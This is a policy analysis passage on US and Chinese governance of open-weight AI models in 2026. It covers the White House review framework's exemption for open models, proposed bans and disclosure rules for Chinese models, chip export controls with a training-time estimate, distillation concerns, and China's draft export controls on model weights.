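On August 4 officials explained the new testing framework to AI companies at a closed White House meeting. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities would have to submit them for government review. Open models from American companies such as Nvidia were exempt. The process is formally voluntary, but executives thought refusing was risky.

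Chinese open models appear to be exempt too. Officials told the companies so at the meeting, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times published as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN also reported that the framework excluded open models in general, "at least for now", and Chinese ones entirely. These accounts are compatible with Ramkumar's, since a framework covering only closed American models excludes open models from both countries.

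However, all three reports rely on unnamed people, and the White House did not respond to CNN. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua added that officials might later review an exempt open model if its capabilities improved sharply. Without a public text, developers and outside researchers cannot tell how large an improvement would lead to a review, or whether officials would ask for the model before its weights were public.

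The White House did not publicly explain the exemption. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. In November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models, which is consistent with the 2025 AI Action Plan. The Reuters report, which HuffPost carried as *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, quoted unnamed people who said President Trump and Vice President Vance had backed Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models.

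But officials in the administration disagreed. Bessent proposed an independent AI regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a large say over safety reviews. Before the August meeting, some officials had also considered restricting open models.

The US government loses little by exempting Chinese models from a voluntary programme, because Moonshot was never likely to send it unreleased models. American officials can test a Chinese model once it is available. If the developer offers the model online before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, officials can test it before the weights are released, but they cannot stop the release.

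The exemption for American models has a bigger drawback, because an American developer might have agreed to a test and might have kept the weights private after a bad result. For general models, the exemption can reasonably be defended on the grounds that American open models are weaker than the closed ones the government does test, so officials will already have seen the same abilities. That defence fails for a specialised biological model such as Evo 2, which may be better than every closed chatbot at designing a genome.

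Another reason the framework may not cover biology is that, in Ramkumar's account, a closed model qualifies for testing because of its cyber capabilities. If that is the only criterion, a model that was ordinary at hacking but gave amateurs unusual help with a pathogen would not be reviewed, whether or not its weights were public. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement with the developer.

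### Restrictions on American use

By late November 2026 officials and lawmakers had proposed several ways to limit Chinese models or slow their developers.

| Measure | Position in November 2026 | Possible effect on the next Chinese release |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | In force for DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies; two House chairmen wanted to cover all Chinese models | None, apart from some lost business |
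| Disclosure by American companies | Under discussion, according to unnamed sources | None, apart from some lost business |
| Ban on American hosting or business use | Officials told CNN in August that no ban by executive order was in the works | None, apart from some lost business |
| Entity List | Uren expected new Chinese entries in July | Delay, if the developer loses chips or other American supplies |
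| Chip controls | In force, with a new rule against remote access | Delay, if the developer cannot get enough computing power elsewhere |
| Measures against distillation | Accusations and threats of sanctions | Delay, if the developer depends on answers from American models |

The Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in an order made public in October. Such an order can protect government data and reduce the risk that an agency relies on a model with hidden flaws, but only if agencies know which models they use. In September, Reuters had reported that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

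Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wanted to go much further. Their committees published a joint report on November 20 after a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They recommended banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also wanted to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on these models.

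The chairmen compared Chinese open models to telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The comparison is useful as a warning about dependence, but a model is easier to replace than equipment on thousands of cell towers. Cursor's owner told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. A company that has downloaded the weights can also keep running them if the Chinese developer stops cooperating.

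The Treasury Department and Kratsios's office considered a milder measure to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Companies would have to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three unnamed people described the plan to Reuters, whose report Hindustan Times published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, said it runs a limited number of Chinese open models through approved American providers and keeps its data separate.

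American companies such as Amazon Web Services offer Chinese models on their own servers. If the government banned this hosting but still let companies use the models, some customers might switch to the Chinese developer's own service, which would be worse for their privacy.

Hosting limits might inconvenience some attackers, since an amateur who wanted a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a foreign host or a rented server. But American hosts can screen requests and report suspicious customers, much as operators of closed models can, and American investigators would lose those reports if attackers moved to foreign hosts. The limits wouldn't affect smaller models that attackers can run at home.

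Tech Policy Press published an argument for some kind of ban anyway. Its author thought mandatory reviews would be ineffective unless the government could keep people from using models that failed, and compared the objection that criminals would ignore a ban to the slogan that "only outlaws will have guns". The comparison is fair in that a law can be useful without stopping everyone. But a gun law can reduce the number of guns in circulation, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can make another for almost nothing.

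None of these restrictions gives defenders more time before the next Chinese release, except perhaps by reducing the Chinese developer's income. That effect is probably small when the developer gives its weights away, although the House chairmen wrote that China had begun to make money from its open models. CNAS (2026) complained that Chinese models were displacing American open-source developers. A ban on business use might help the American developers win customers, but this would be industrial policy and would not keep a dangerous model from anyone.

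### Chips and the Entity List

Khawam argued that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints." Computing power is the most obvious candidate because a Chinese developer needs it to train the next model.

The Entity List restricts exports to named companies. If Commerce listed Moonshot, an American supplier would need a licence to send it controlled goods or technology. Americans could still download Kimi K3, because a download from Moonshot is not an export to it. A listing also might not stop a developer from releasing models. Commerce listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company still published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The listing might have delayed that release, but nobody can observe when it would have happened otherwise.

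A listing also does little if the company gets its chips through someone else. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a substantial part of the computing power behind its Kimi models. Other Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres. In November the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, announced an interim rule intended to stop this remote access, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The rule addresses a gap in the chip controls, but it is too recent to know whether it has delayed a model.

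A simple calculation shows how a shortage of chips could cause a delay. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The training run would take

(2 × 10^25) / (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

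With half as many chips it would take 58 days, so the controls would have gained about a month. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 145 days with all the chips and 290 with half of them, a delay of nearly five months. The controls therefore gain more time as models grow. The real delay could be longer, because developers also need chips for experiments and serving customers, or shorter if they find a more efficient training method.

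Amodei considered chip controls the most direct way to stop China from overtaking the United States, and thought they would indirectly reduce misuse by slowing the development of models that American law cannot reach. Moonshot's alleged Blackwell chips suggest that enforcement is weak. Cheung and Wang (2026) also point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their hardware for. If this helps them make good substitutes for Nvidia's chips, American controls will gain less time in later years. Just Security published a broader criticism, that American policy relies on old assumptions about where the chokepoints are.

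### Distillation

Amodei wrote that distillation uses computing power much more efficiently than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, stopping distillation would increase the delay caused by chip controls.

The House chairmen found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. Federal investigators had identified Chinese developers who collected the models' answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. The chairmen also criticised American data-labelling companies for supplying training data to Chinese developers. These findings support the view that China depends on American technology, but do not show how many months a developer would lose without it.

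American companies can look for suspicious accounts, limit how many answers a customer gets, and share information about the methods they discover. The government can threaten sanctions, as Bessent did, although Reuters reported on November 18 that officials had not yet punished Chinese AI companies for the practice. A developer can get around account limits by opening new accounts or buying answers from an intermediary, but a laboratory that needs millions of answers is easier to notice than an amateur who asks a few dozen questions.

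The rules must also allow legitimate distillation. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one they own or have permission to use. The signatories of the July letter feared that officials would restrict this practice, and they wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction. Amodei agreed with them about that.

If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, a Chinese laboratory could run it privately and collect as many answers as it liked, and no one could cut off its access. Measures against distillation therefore work best while the strongest American models remain closed. A ban on publishing such a model would protect those measures, and might delay the next Chinese release as well as the American one.

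The House chairmen did not resolve this tension. They wanted a national programme to produce better American open models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. In effect, American developers would distil closed models with permission and publish the results. Chinese developers could download a model that already contained some of what they had been trying to extract. The damage would be small if the published models were no better than existing Chinese ones, but such models might not win back many users.

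Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a bargain that faces the same problem. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests. It thought that, within a narrow range of capability, a model could beat Chinese alternatives and still be safe to publish. If a model is only slightly ahead of the best Chinese one, blocking it would buy little time, so the institute is probably right that the benefits of publishing could outweigh the risks. That judgement would change if the model had a large lead in a dangerous ability, which the independent tests would have to detect.

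Congress was also considering a less demanding way to support American models, a bill to promote their adoption and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026). The bill could affect which models people choose, but not when new models are released.

### Signs that China may close its models

China might lengthen the delay by restricting its own developers. Reuters reported on July 7 that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release, as CNAS (2026) noted. Yet on July 17 President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI, while warning about the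 speed of progress.

Cheung and Wang saw a compromise emerging in August, under which China would let developers publish basic models freely but would review more advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. The government has good reasons to keep some models open, because they win Chinese companies foreign users and help make up for the companies' shortage of computing power.

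On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls. ChinaTalk's close reading finds that developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a respected evaluation of performance, usage, safety or some other quality.

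The Biden administration used the first figure in its 2023 order and its 2025 export rule. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above it, but four above the parameter limit, including Kimi K3. The ranking test could catch many more, since organisations rank models differently and a model might need to do well on only one list. Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, is narrower and also mentions training on "important data", meaning information that might harm China's security, economy or public safety if leaked.

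The draft does not ban open release. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, it exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let an export go ahead once the developer had registered it. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through websites and online services. The registration requirement took effect immediately, and the ministry accepted comments on the rest of the draft until November 15.

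The ministry justified the controls by warning that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries or government systems. American officials had made a similar argument when they controlled closed weights in 2025. The two governments therefore have some common interest, and Amodei thought limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons might be possible. But when Xi arrived in Washington for a summit on September 24, Hedlin complained that what to do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention.

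CNAS introduced its October paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by describing the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thought Beijing was showing it could stop the supply without doing so now. Events up to early December fit Thorbecke's more cautious reading. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5, three weeks after the draft appeared, although the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. But ChinaTalk had pointed out that developers had an incentive to publish before the final rules, so this release does not show that Beijing will allow the next one.

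An American restriction could buy much more time if Beijing kept Chinese models private. For example, a ban that blocks an American model in month 4 buys three months if a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent in month 7. If Beijing instead keeps the Chinese model private and the next comparable open model comes from France in month 13, the ban buys nine months. Amateurs would have to wait the full nine months, but the Chinese government could use the Chinese model from month 7.

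A ban would also hurt the United States more in that case, because foreign companies looking to replace Chinese models could not get American ones. And Beijing could end the longer delay at any time by approving a single release.
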